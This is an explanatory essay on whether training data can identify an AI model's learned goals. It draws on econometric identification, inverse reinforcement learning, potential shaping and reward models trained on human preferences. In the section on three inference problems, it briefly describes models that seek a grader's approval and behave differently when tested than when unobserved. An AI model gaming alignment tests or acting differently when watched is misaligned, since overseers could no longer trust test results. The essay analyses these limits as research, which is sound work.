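# What training data can and cannot determine about a model's learned goals

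## What it means for data to determine a goal

Developers train an AI model on a limited range of situations and then use it in others. Several goals can fit everything the model did in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. Suppose developers fine-tune a language model (train it further on a small set of examples), and in every example the model recommends an inexpensive American cheese over a costly European one, such as cream cheese over Brie. A preference for cheap things would produce those answers, and so would a preference for American things or a preference only for certain cheeses. Now a user asks the model to choose between an expensive American car and a cheap imported one. A model that prefers cheap things picks the import, a model that prefers American things picks the American car, and a model that only prefers certain cheeses has no reason to pick either.

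If the developers wanted thrift, then thrift is the intended goal and patriotism is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that recommends the same or nearly the same behaviour in training. The cheese examples are ambiguous data because the goals recommend the same choice in all of them, while the question about cars is a distinguishing situation because the goals recommend different answers. Models that make identical choices can also give different reasons for them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained two models to prefer the same cheeses, and the models justified the preference differently, though their training material had spelled out the reasons.

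A million more cheese examples of the same kind would not help the developers determine the model's goal. Econometricians, the economists who study how to draw conclusions from data, have worked on this kind of problem for about a century and call it identification.

### Identification in econometrics

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of more than two dozen uses of the word "identification", defines it broadly enough to cover goals. In this definition, φ (phi) is everything that unlimited data of a given kind would reveal, θ (theta) is whatever someone wants to know, and a set of assumptions connects the two. (Economists call these assumptions "the model", which here doesn't mean an AI model.) The data identify θ if only one value of θ is possible given φ and the assumptions. In the cheese case, φ is the full pattern of answers to questions like those in the examples, θ is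 the goal, and at least three goals are consistent with the same φ.

The textbook example is supply and demand. Every recorded price and quantity lies where a supply curve crosses a demand curve, so a plot of them need not trace either curve. According to Lewbel, the economist Philip Wright seems to have been the first to see this, in 1915. An apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was actually a supply curve, because demand had shifted back and forth and moved the crossing points along the supply curve.

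Let X be price, Y quantity and Z consumers' income, each measured from its average. Supply follows Y = aX + ε and demand follows Y = bX + cZ + U, where ε and U stand for unrecorded influences unrelated to income. Where supply equals demand, one more unit of income raises the price by c/(a − b) and the quantity by ac/(a − b), on average. With unlimited data, we can learn both effects. Dividing the effect on quantity by the effect on price gives a, the slope of supply. This works only if income shifts demand (c is not zero), and only because the equations assume that income has no direct influence on supply.

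The slope of demand, b, remains unknown. If a = 2, b = −1 and c = 3, an extra unit of income raises the price by 1 and the quantity by 2. If b = −0.4 and c = 2.4, the effects are the same, and a suitable change in U makes everything else in the data match as well. But the two versions give different predictions for a sales tax, which nobody has tried. A tax of one unit would cut the quantity sold by two thirds of a unit if b is −1, and by one third if b is −0.4. The same problem arises with learned goals, because hypotheses that agree on all the existing data give different predictions for a new situation.

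These limits would remain even with unlimited observations of the same kind. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first formalising the separation between identification and statistical inference in 1949. Koopmans imagined an investigator who already knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, and asked what that investigator still could not work out. More observations reduce sampling error, but only a different kind of data or further assumptions can reduce an identification problem. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, describe statistical inference as "how" to learn from data and identification as "what" can be learned from it.

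### Observational equivalence and the identified set

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the data. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, give an elementary proof that neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power can separate such hypotheses. Suppose two possible states of the world imply the same distribution of data at every sample size but different values of a quantity θ. An estimator, which is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at θ, is reliable in both states only if the probability that its guess is close to the true value approaches one in each state as the sample grows. But the samples follow the same distribution in both states, and no single guess is close to both values, so the two probabilities can never sum to more than one. The proof applies to any estimator, however complex. A larger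 neural network trained only on the cheese examples therefore can't separate such hypotheses any better than a small one can, unless it has information from another source.

The identified set contains every hypothesis compatible with the stated assumptions and unlimited data of a given kind. Economists call it point identification when the set has one member, and partial identification when the data rule out some hypotheses but leave more than one. Lewbel illustrates partial identification with household budgets. If a survey records only the share of its budget that each household spends on food, and the average is 30%, then the average share spent on clothing must lie between 0 and 70%. Similarly, the cheese examples rule out both a general liking for French products and a general liking for expensive ones.

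An identifying restriction is an assumption that shrinks the identified set but is not itself checked by the data. The dictionary article *identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) uses a quantity whose average equals μ₁ − μ₂. The data determine only the difference, so if it is 4, infinitely many pairs of values fit. Assuming that μ₂ is three times μ₁ leaves one pair, μ₁ = −2 and μ₂ = −6. In the market example, assuming that the unrecorded influences on supply are uncorrelated with those on demand would fix the slope of demand. No amount of price records could show that assumption to be false, because some demand slope makes it fit whatever the records contain, so support for it has to come from outside the data.

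Economists call a restriction a normalisation when imposing it loses nothing of substance. For example, doubling every number in a system of rewards leaves the ranking of all possible behaviour unchanged, so no behaviour could distinguish the original from the doubled version, and fixing the unit of measurement loses nothing. Lewbel cautions that whether a restriction is harmless in this way depends on how the answer will be used. In a study of how many dollars people would pay for a product, the unit carries meaning, and an arbitrary choice of scale gives wrong results. For goals, the corresponding mistake would be to treat thrift and patriotism as two descriptions of one goal because they lead to the same choice of cheese, even though they lead to different choices when the model buys a car.

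### Why the question needs assumptions before it has an answer

Lewbel remarks that identification "always requires a model", even in a purely experimental setting. Assigning patients to treatments by coin flip removes one source of trouble, but the trial still depends on the assumptions that patients do not drop out selectively, that the measurements are right, and that one patient's treatment does not affect another's health.

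Anyone who asks whether training data determine a goal needs similar assumptions: a list of candidate goals, a rule connecting a goal to behaviour, such as that the model always or usually does what the goal recommends, and an account of how the examples came about. The answer depends heavily on the list. If thrift and patriotism are the only candidates, a single question about cars is enough to tell which one the model has. Add a third candidate, thrift in small purchases and patriotism in large ones, and a model that picks the American car might hold either of two goals. We could keep adding candidates like this indefinitely. Manski recalls a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955, in which past observations alone cannot show whether things that have always been green will stay green or turn blue. A scientist who dismisses the prediction that they will turn blue is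 relying on the assumption that physical properties are stable over time.

We can say whether the data determine the goal only after specifying which goals are candidates and how goals lead to actions. Behaviour can reveal a goal if the list of candidates is short enough, but any claim that a test has done so should include the test's assumptions. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, quotes a 1950 warning by Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl against choosing a model's assumptions in order to make the interesting quantities identifiable. Stronger assumptions can make more quantities identifiable, but they also make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

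### What tests on part of the situations imply about the rest

Manski begins with no assumptions about the missing data and works out what can still be concluded. Molinari retells the original problem, from 1989. Researchers interview a random sample of homeless people and return six months later to find out what share of the whole group now has a home, but they can locate only some of the people they interviewed.

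Replace the people with situations. Suppose a developer's tests cover 80% of the situations that a model will meet in use, counted by how often they come up, and the model behaves as intended in 95% of those. Write r for the unknown rate in the other 20%. The overall rate of intended behaviour is then

0.95 × 0.80 + r × 0.20 = 0.76 + 0.20r.

Since r is between 0 and 1, the overall rate is between 76% and 96%. This range is 20 percentage points wide because the tests leave out 20% of situations.

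More tests of the same kind make both ends of the interval more precise but leave them 20 points apart. A thousand randomly chosen tests give the 95% figure to within about 1.4 percentage points, and a hundred thousand give it to within about 0.14. To narrow the interval, the developer has to test new kinds of situations. If the tests covered 90% of use and the success rate stayed at 95%, the interval would run from 85.5% to 95.5%.

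The alternative is to assume something about r, and the result depends heavily on what:

| Assumption about the untested situations | Overall rate of intended behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 76% to 96% |
| The model does no better there than in the tests | 76% to 95% |
| The model behaves as intended in at least half of them | 86% to 96% |
| The model does exactly as well there as in the tests | 95% |

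Only the assumption in the last row yields a single number, and people make it tacitly whenever they quote a test score as if it described a model's behaviour in general. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Manski regards it as rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is doubtful for AI models in particular because developers test the situations they can think of and stage safely, rather than a random sample of future use. The situations they leave out may be the ones in which a proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. A model with the intended goal might then be near the top of the interval and a model with a proxy goal near the bottom, even though their test results are identical.

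Critics have long objected that bounds of this kind are too wide to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the statistician William Cochran tried the idea on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave it up for that reason. Manski replies that the width accurately reflects how little the data establish, and that a narrower answer requires an assumption someone is prepared to defend. That seems right as a starting point, but a developer deciding whether to release a model will seldom be able to stop there. The interval also gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a disaster, so even a high lower bound may offer little reassurance.

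### Rewards, policies and learned objectives

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text. A reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour. Theorists assume that an agent maximises the discounted sum of these numbers, in which later steps count for less.

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a reward function chosen by the developers scores its actions, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward affects the parameters only through the scores of actions the model took in training, so any internal procedure that generated the same actions would have received the same scores. After training, the model computes its actions from its parameters, whether or not anything is still scoring them. Training a model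 on a reward function therefore does not establish that the model has acquired that function as its goal.

People disagree about what goals a model learns. Some predict that powerful AI systems will learn to value reward for its own sake. Others reply that reward only shapes a collection of context-specific habits, while still others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. According to the essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, all of these views have the same justification, which is that a system with any of the proposed motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Because this justification supports every view equally, it gives no reason to prefer one over the others. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a mathematical treatment, makes a related point about theorems showing that capable agents have an accurate picture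 of their environment. Those theorems take the agent's goal as given, but a trained agent may have learned a goal that correlated with the training objective during training and is unrelated to it elsewhere.

A model can end up with the wrong goal in at least two ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term goal misspecification for cases where the goal that a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and goal misgeneralisation for cases where the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. In the second case, the model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. A faultless reward function prevents misspecification but does not by itself prevent misgeneralisation, because its rewards can be consistent with more than one goal in the situations that training included.

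A model's learned objective, or learned goal, is the goal that best predicts what the trained model does, including in situations it was not trained on. This behavioural definition follows a line of work that Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe and then criticise in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. On that account, a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "this mouse is optimising for cheese" predicts its turns. The mouse's policy already contains all of its behaviour, but a goal is useful for forecasting. Nobody can write down what a large model would do in every possible state, and a goal, where one fits, compresses the policy into a statement short enough to apply to untested cases. Developers want to know about goals mostly because of those cases, since they can observe the model's behaviour directly in the cases they have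 tested.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise several objections to the definition. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so the mouse's behaviour carries no information about its goal. A stone that cannot move does as well at getting cheese as a stone can, so the definition has to distinguish lacking a goal from lacking the means to pursue it. The most awkward objection is that a goal can be described more or less specifically, since the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal description fits a system.

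Much of this objection is compatible with the definition. The empty maze shows that some situations are uninformative, and the stone shows that an investigator should establish what a system can do before inferring what it is aiming at. How finely to describe a goal is a question of identification. "This cheese" and "any cheese" predict different behaviour once someone swaps the piece, so a test can separate them, while two descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every possible situation differ only by a normalisation. The objection still holds in that the list of possible refinements never ends, so "the goal that best predicts" means the best among stated candidates. There may also be no good candidate. If reward produces a collection of habits, every short description of a goal may predict the model's behaviour poorly, and it would then be misleading to say that the model has a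 learned objective.

### Three inference problems

Researchers ask whether data determine a goal in three different settings, and the word "data" changes its meaning between them.

| Question | Data (φ) | Unknown (θ) | Where the assumptions come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which goal does training produce? | Training examples or rewards | The learned objective of the resulting model | Architecture, optimiser, earlier training, random choices |
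| Which goal can an observer infer from a trained model? | The model's behaviour in situations that the observer can record or stage | The learned objective of that model | How a goal leads to actions, and whether the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it |
| Which reward can an algorithm infer from people? | Human actions, or human choices between alternatives | A reward function that represents what people want | How closely, and in what manner, people act on their preferences |

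What training produces is a question about the outcome of a physical process, not about what anyone can infer. If developers fixed the data, the architecture, the optimiser and every random choice, training would produce one particular model with whatever learned goal it has. The data leave the goal open if the goal changes when the other factors change and the data stay the same. Experimenters can check this by retraining on the same data and varying the rest. Inductive bias is whatever makes one of several outcomes that fit the data equally well more likely. If that bias is strong and well understood, the result could be predictable even from thoroughly ambiguous data.

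Someone studying a finished model can deliberately construct situations that distinguish between possible goals, which the training process cannot do. The cheese examples do not separate thrift from patriotism, but a few questions about cars might. However, the model may respond to being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) warns that a model that aims at a grader's approval may score well on alignment tests for that reason. When a model's behavior in a situation is related to whether that situation is observed, extrapolation from tested to untested cases fails. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in econometric terms, noting that hypotheses about a model's alignment can be observationally equivalent under a testing regime but predict different behavior outside it.

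Inferring a reward from people has the longest theoretical literature of the three. Inverse reinforcement learning, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes it, tries to recover an agent's objective from its actions and observations. Other methods start from people's choices between pairs of options, but even unlimited choices may not determine the reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that when people's choices reflect several objectives at once, comparisons cannot identify the individual objectives. With two objectives and sufficiently varied comparisons, the data determine the objectives except for their scale and which is which. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the data.

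Results from one of these settings are easily misapplied to another. For example, a theorem showing that human behaviour fits many reward functions would not imply that reinforcement learning produces an unpredictable goal, because there the developers give the training process one exact reward function and do not need to infer anything about people. Similarly, an algorithm that recovered human preferences perfectly would give developers the right reward function, but it would not determine what a model trained on that function comes to pursue.

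We cannot straightforwardly infer whether an observer can identify a model's goal from results about which goals training produces. Retraining on the same cheese examples might sometimes produce a thrifty model and sometimes a patriotic one, yet an observer could tell which it was by asking the model about cars. Conversely, training might produce the same goal every time, but an observer who could ask only about cheese would be unable to identify it.

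Inferring a goal from a trained model most closely resembles inferring a reward from people. Both involve reasoning backwards from behaviour to something that would explain it, and both can use the same mathematics, but the assumptions may not carry over. A theorem about an expert who always takes the best available action applies to a language model only if the model also acts optimally for some reward function, and anyone who uses the theorem has to argue for that separately.

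## Proofs about which reward functions behaviour leaves open

Proofs about inferring a reward from behaviour usually assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, so there is no sampling error, and knows how the agent turns a reward into actions. Even then, many rewards fit the agent's behaviour. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how these rewards differ for several kinds of agent.

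### Counting the payoffs that choices cannot reveal

Dynamic discrete choice is the branch of econometrics that studies people and firms who choose repeatedly among a few options while thinking about the future. A well-known example is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace a bus engine. In each period, the decision-maker sees the state (the engine's mileage) and picks an action (keep the engine or replace it). Each action has a payoff that depends on the state, to which the economist adds a random term that only the decision-maker sees. The decision-maker maximises the discounted sum of these payoffs over time.

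With A actions and X states, there are AX unknown payoffs. The data show how often the agent takes each action in each state. These frequencies sum to one within a state, so each state supplies only A − 1 independent numbers. That gives (A − 1)X numbers for AX unknowns, which leaves X free parameters, even under economists' usual assumption that the discount factor and the distribution of the random influences are known. The result goes back to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) expresses it as a formula.

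Pick any action as a reference and call it J. Write r_a for the list of payoffs from action a, one for each state, and F_a for the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after action a. The discount factor γ (gamma) is the weight of a payoff one step from now relative to a payoff now. Then for every other action

r_a = M_a r_J + b_a, where M_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹.

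I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The economist can compute M_a and b_a from the data, but the data don't determine r_J. For any payoffs the economist chooses for the reference action, the formula gives payoffs for the other actions that reproduce the observed choices exactly.

To derive the formula, let V be the list of state values, meaning the discounted total that the agent can expect from each state onwards. A state's value equals the payoff of taking action a there, plus the discounted value of wherever a leads, plus a correction ψ_a, because a is not always the best choice. This gives V = r_a + γF_aV + ψ_a, where the correction depends only on the choice frequencies and the known distribution of the random influences. Rearranging gives r_a = (I − γF_a)V − ψ_a. The same equation for action J gives V in terms of r_J, and substituting that V gives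 the formula, with b_a = M_aψ_J − ψ_a. The X free numbers are in effect the state values, which choices never determine.

If actions do not affect the next state, M_a reduces to I and the data determine only the difference r_a − r_J, just as they determine only the difference between μ₁ and μ₂.

To get a unique answer, an economist has to add X restrictions from outside the data. Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage, which supplies X − 1 restrictions, and that running a new engine costs nothing, which supplies the last one. In studies of firms that enter and leave a market, researchers usually set fixed costs, entry costs or scrap values to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find this hard to justify, because data on entry costs and scrap values are extremely rare. If fixed costs are actually positive, setting them to zero makes the estimated profits too high.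 The estimated entry costs must then be too high as well, because otherwise the model would predict more entry than actually occurs. Errors of this kind make the estimated payoffs wrong, but they leave some forecasts of new behaviour unaffected.

### Potential shaping

Computer scientists call their version of the problem inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first defined it formally in 2000. Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell already acknowledged that many rewards fit the same policy, and worked out which ones fit an optimal agent when the reward depends only on the state. A year earlier, Ng and Russell had described potential shaping with Daishi Harada. It is a way of changing a reward that never alters which policies are optimal.

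Choose any function Φ (a capital phi, unrelated to the φ that stood for data) that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. The new reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s' is

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

At each step, the agent's reward increases by the discounted potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. The amount added on entering a state equals the discounted value of the amount subtracted on leaving it one step later, so these terms cancel along any path, except for the potential subtracted for the starting state. Every path from a given start therefore loses the same amount, and the ranking of those paths doesn't change.

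An example world has two states, s1 and s2, and the agent can move to either one at each step. The reward R is 1 for every step that ends in s2 and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.5. The potentials are Φ(s1) = 0 and Φ(s2) = 4.

| Step | R | R' |
|---|---|---|
| s1 to s1 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| s1 to s2 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 3 |
| s2 to s2 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −1 |
| s2 to s1 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 |

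Under R, the best policy is to go to s2 and stay there. Each step then earns 1, so the discounted total from either state is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

Under R', the agent loses 1 for every step it stays in s2, for a discounted total of −2. Leaving s2 is worse. The agent loses 4 at once, and its best move from s1 is to go straight back, which is worth 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, so leaving is worth −4 + 0.5 × 2 = −3. Starting from s1, the agent gets 2 by going to s2 immediately, 1 by waiting a step first, and 0 by never going. So the best policy under R' is also to go to s2 and stay.

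R rewards every step spent in s2 and R' penalises each one, yet an optimal agent behaves identically under both. Someone who inferred R' might conclude that the agent was stuck in a place it disliked. An imperfect agent whose mistakes depend on how much they lose would make them equally often under both rewards, because a single wrong move loses exactly 1 in either state under either reward. For an agent that plans further ahead, the optimal behaviour does differ between the two rewards.

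This example also fits the economists' count. There are two actions and two states, hence four payoffs and two observed frequencies. Suppose the agent goes to s2 about 73% of the time from either state, which is what the usual model of random influences predicts when a mistake costs 1. With "go to s1" as the reference action, the formula becomes

payoff(s1 to s2) = 1 + 1.5 × payoff(s1 to s1) − 0.5 × payoff(s2 to s1)

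payoff(s2 to s2) = 1 + 0.5 × payoff(s1 to s1) + 0.5 × payoff(s2 to s1).

Entering 0 for both payoffs on the right gives R. Entering 0 and −4 gives 3 and −1, which is R'. The X numbers that stay free in the economists' count are the values of a potential function, one per state. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) has the same count. Removing the differences that never affect the ranking of policies, except differences in scale, leaves a set of rewards with (A − 1)X dimensions.

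### What each kind of data leaves open

Whether it matters that R and R' are indistinguishable depends on how the reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) builds a general framework on this observation. It treats a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns the unlimited data the source would produce if that reward were the true one. Two rewards belong to the same group if the function returns the same data for both. This division of all rewards into groups is the source's invariance partition, and the group that contains the true reward is the identified set.

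A use of the reward is also a function, such as one that takes a reward and returns the best policy. A use tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if all the rewards within each group give the same result. When the data are the agent's actions, R and R' fall in the same group. An engineer who wants a robot to follow the agent's best policy can use either reward. A welfare economist who wants to know whether each period in s2 makes the agent better off cannot, because the two rewards give opposite answers.

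The framework also implies that if an algorithm computes its answer only from an intermediate quantity, such as the agent's policy, it cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce the same value of that quantity.

Besides potential shaping and a change of scale, one other change to a reward often goes unnoticed. It concerns actions with uncertain results. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 for the two results have the same average as rewards of 0 and 2, and an agent that cares about averages treats them alike. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution. Their main theorems establish what remains open for different kinds of data:

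| Data, in unlimited quantity | What stays open about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the actions that are optimal in each state | Everything except which actions are optimal |
| How often a noisily rational agent takes each action, with a known level of noise | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of steps that can never happen |
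| Noisy comparisons between complete runs from a starting state | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach |
| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |

The behaviour of an agent that never makes a mistake doesn't show how bad its mistakes would have been. In the two-state world, the optimal policy would be the same if R assigned −1000 instead of 0 to every step that ends in s1. An observer who sees only the paths that an optimal agent takes learns even less. If the agent starts in s2 and never leaves, its path doesn't show what it would do in s1.

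A noisily rational (Boltzmann-rational) agent chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their value, so an observer can learn from its mistakes. If it almost never goes to s1, the observer can infer that going there is worse than the alternatives, and by how much. The observer still cannot distinguish R from R'. But rewards that differ by potential shaping and redistribution rank all policies the same way, so this remaining ambiguity does no harm for most purposes within one environment.

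Comparisons can rule out more reward functions, because they can include behaviour the agent would never choose. If a judge compares one step of staying in s2 with one step of staying in s1, the step in s2 is better by 1 under R and worse by 1 under R'. But if the judge compares only complete runs that begin in s1, the comparisons cannot separate R from R', because the potential of s1 is 0 and each run therefore has the same total under both.

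Noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward function than error-free ones. In the standard model, a judge prefers the better of two runs with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their total rewards. The judge prefers the better run 73% of the time when d is 1 and 88% of the time when d is 2, so the error rate reveals the size of the difference. A judge who never errs reveals only the order. Suppose a bad outcome is worth 0, a fair one 1, and an excellent one either 10 or 1.5. A coin flip between bad and excellent is worth 5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so it is better than a certain fair outcome only in the first. An error-free judge ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so the rankings can't determine which option is better. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues single out error-free comparisons as insufficient for finding the best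 policy in some environments.

### Reward models trained on human preferences

Developers of language models often collect people's comparisons of outputs and use them to train a reward model, a neural network whose scores predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. They then use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The theorems support this practice in theory, because noisy comparisons narrow down the reward function more than expert demonstrations do, and the remaining ambiguity does not affect which policy is best if the environment stays fixed.

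According to Skalse and colleagues, the favourable results depend very heavily on the precise form assumed for the judges' errors. Suppose 73% of people prefer one answer to another. Under the standard model, that means the preferred answer is one unit better in quality. But it could equally mean that about three quarters of people feel strongly one way and the rest feel strongly the other way, in which case no single number describes the difference. The proof that comparisons cannot separate three or more objectives shows a related weakness.

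The way developers collect comparisons leaves another gap. Annotators usually choose between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 50 points to every answer's score on one prompt and subtracting 50 on another would change none of those choices. This doesn't matter when the model has to pick an answer to a given prompt. But the data give no basis for comparing scores between prompts, for example to decide whether a model serves people better on medical questions than on poetry.

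The theorems assume unlimited comparisons over all possible behaviour, but in practice annotators see only a sample of outputs from some existing model. If later training moves a model towards outputs unlike any in that sample, the reward model's scores for them depend mostly on its inductive bias. Skalse and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible when the situations a reward model learns from barely overlap with those it is used in.

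### When the agent's planning ability is also unknown

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into actions. But people make systematic mistakes, and nobody has a complete theory of them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if the observer has to infer both the reward and how the agent plans.

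Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a reward into a policy a planner. A planner includes all of a person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An explanation of someone's behaviour is a pair, a planner and a reward, such that the planner applied to the reward gives the observed policy. Their first theorem is that every reward belongs to some such pair. To prove it, they choose the planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping because it covers all rewards, and watching the person in further environments need not reduce it. It also leaves anyone trying to help the person without a safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier result that, whatever policy the helper adopts, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

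Results of this kind often disappear once the observer prefers simple explanations, as scientists do. A planner that ignores its reward seems contrived, so perhaps a preference for simplicity would rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they compare sensible explanations with three absurd ones:

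- The person has no preferences at all and simply acts out the policy.
- The person takes whatever action pays most immediately, and the reward pays 1 for each action the person in fact takes.
- The person always takes the action that pays least, and the reward penalises exactly the actions the person takes.

The simplest explanation of the behaviour is the one with the shortest program, whether or not it is sensible. Adding a few lines that apply its planner to its reward gives a program for the policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any one of the absurd explanations. Each absurd explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. The reward can also be reversed with little added length. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of its reward before applying p, which adds only two minus signs. We therefore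 cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants something and pursues it fairly well from a person who wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it.

The weak point in the argument is the phrase "slightly longer", because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable language, meaning one in which operations such as negation are short to write. This seems a mild assumption. They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of human planning would have to include how strong that effect is for chocolate and for wine. This second claim is a conjecture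 supported by examples. But the proof that the explanations are nearly equal in length is already enough to show that we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to do. All the explanations produce the same policy, so choosing the wrong one matters little to someone who only wants to predict the agent and expects its way of planning to stay the same. But a machine that tries to give people what they want could do enormous harm if it inferred −R when they want R. For an observer of an AI model, the importance of the choice is somewhere in between, because models get better at planning. Further training that improved planning would reverse the behaviour of a model that is bad at pursuing −R, while a model that is good at pursuing R would keep behaving as before.

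In practice, no observer is so ignorant. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, which econometricians would call identifying restrictions. Assuming noisy rationality, for example, shrinks the identified set from every possible reward to those that rank all policies in the same order.

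### When the assumed model of behaviour is wrong

People are not noisily rational either, so the value of the reply depends on how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward becomes unacceptable. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) examine when an algorithm still finds an acceptable reward if it assumes one model of behaviour while the person follows another.

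Their most encouraging theorem concerns an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality and has to find a reward with the right optimal policies. The algorithm succeeds if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes. Suppose someone in the two-state world goes to s2 60% of the time from s1 and 90% of the time from s2, because s1 is full of distractions. The algorithm will wrongly infer that mistakes lose more reward in s2, but it will correctly infer that the best policy is to go to s2 and stay.

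The assumption that a person's most frequent action is the best one is weak, and it restores much of what can be inferred about reward from behaviour, but it is false in some cases. If a smoker wants to quit but smokes on most days, the algorithm would infer that they want to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann note more generally that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that the person wanted to fail. Records of the smoker's behaviour alone cannot show whether they want to smoke, because inferring this from how often they smoke requires the assumption itself.

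The algorithm can tolerate fewer mistakes if it has to rank all policies correctly instead of only finding the best. In that case, it can be wrong only about the overall level of noise. An algorithm that assumes perfect optimality can tolerate no mistakes, even when it only needs to find the best policies.

These results assume that the algorithm is given the correct rate at which the person discounts the future and the correct outcome of each action. It is very sensitive to errors in either. Suppose there are three places: a start, a middle and an end. Going directly from start to end earns a reward of 5, and going through the middle earns nothing on either leg, so the person mostly goes directly. A second reward function also gives 5 for the direct route, but gives 900 for going from start to middle and −1000 for going from middle to end. At a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is still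 worth 900 − 0.9 × 1000 = 0, so an algorithm that assumes 0.9 cannot distinguish the two reward functions. If the person's actual discount factor is 0.89, the detour is worth 900 − 890 = 10 under the second function. Someone using that function with the correct discount factor would therefore recommend the detour.

In their paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate turn this mechanism into a general theorem. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. For all the standard models of behaviour, an algorithm with the wrong discount factor cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake is. Almost any two rewards picked at random are about that far apart, so this amounts to no guarantee at all. In practice, estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

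The same holds for mistakes about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent on a grid with a slippery floor, where steering in any direction carries it straight ahead or to either diagonal with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, the average reward for steering right is 1 under both functions, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and the agent behaves identically. On a dry floor, where the agent moves exactly as it steers, it would do better going right under the first function and left under the second.

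This can cause trouble even when everyone is right about the floor, if the reward is learned on one floor and used on another. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action leads to different results in the two environments, its average reward in the new environment could be anything. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where a step ends. If they depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible and this particular problem goes away.

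Small errors in the observed policy can distort the inferred reward just as badly. An agent that is nearly indifferent between two options behaves almost the same whichever one it slightly prefers, yet the two possible rewards are opposites. Excluding very small rewards does not help, because a reward with large values may consist almost entirely of shaping terms, which have no effect on behaviour, plus a tiny preference.

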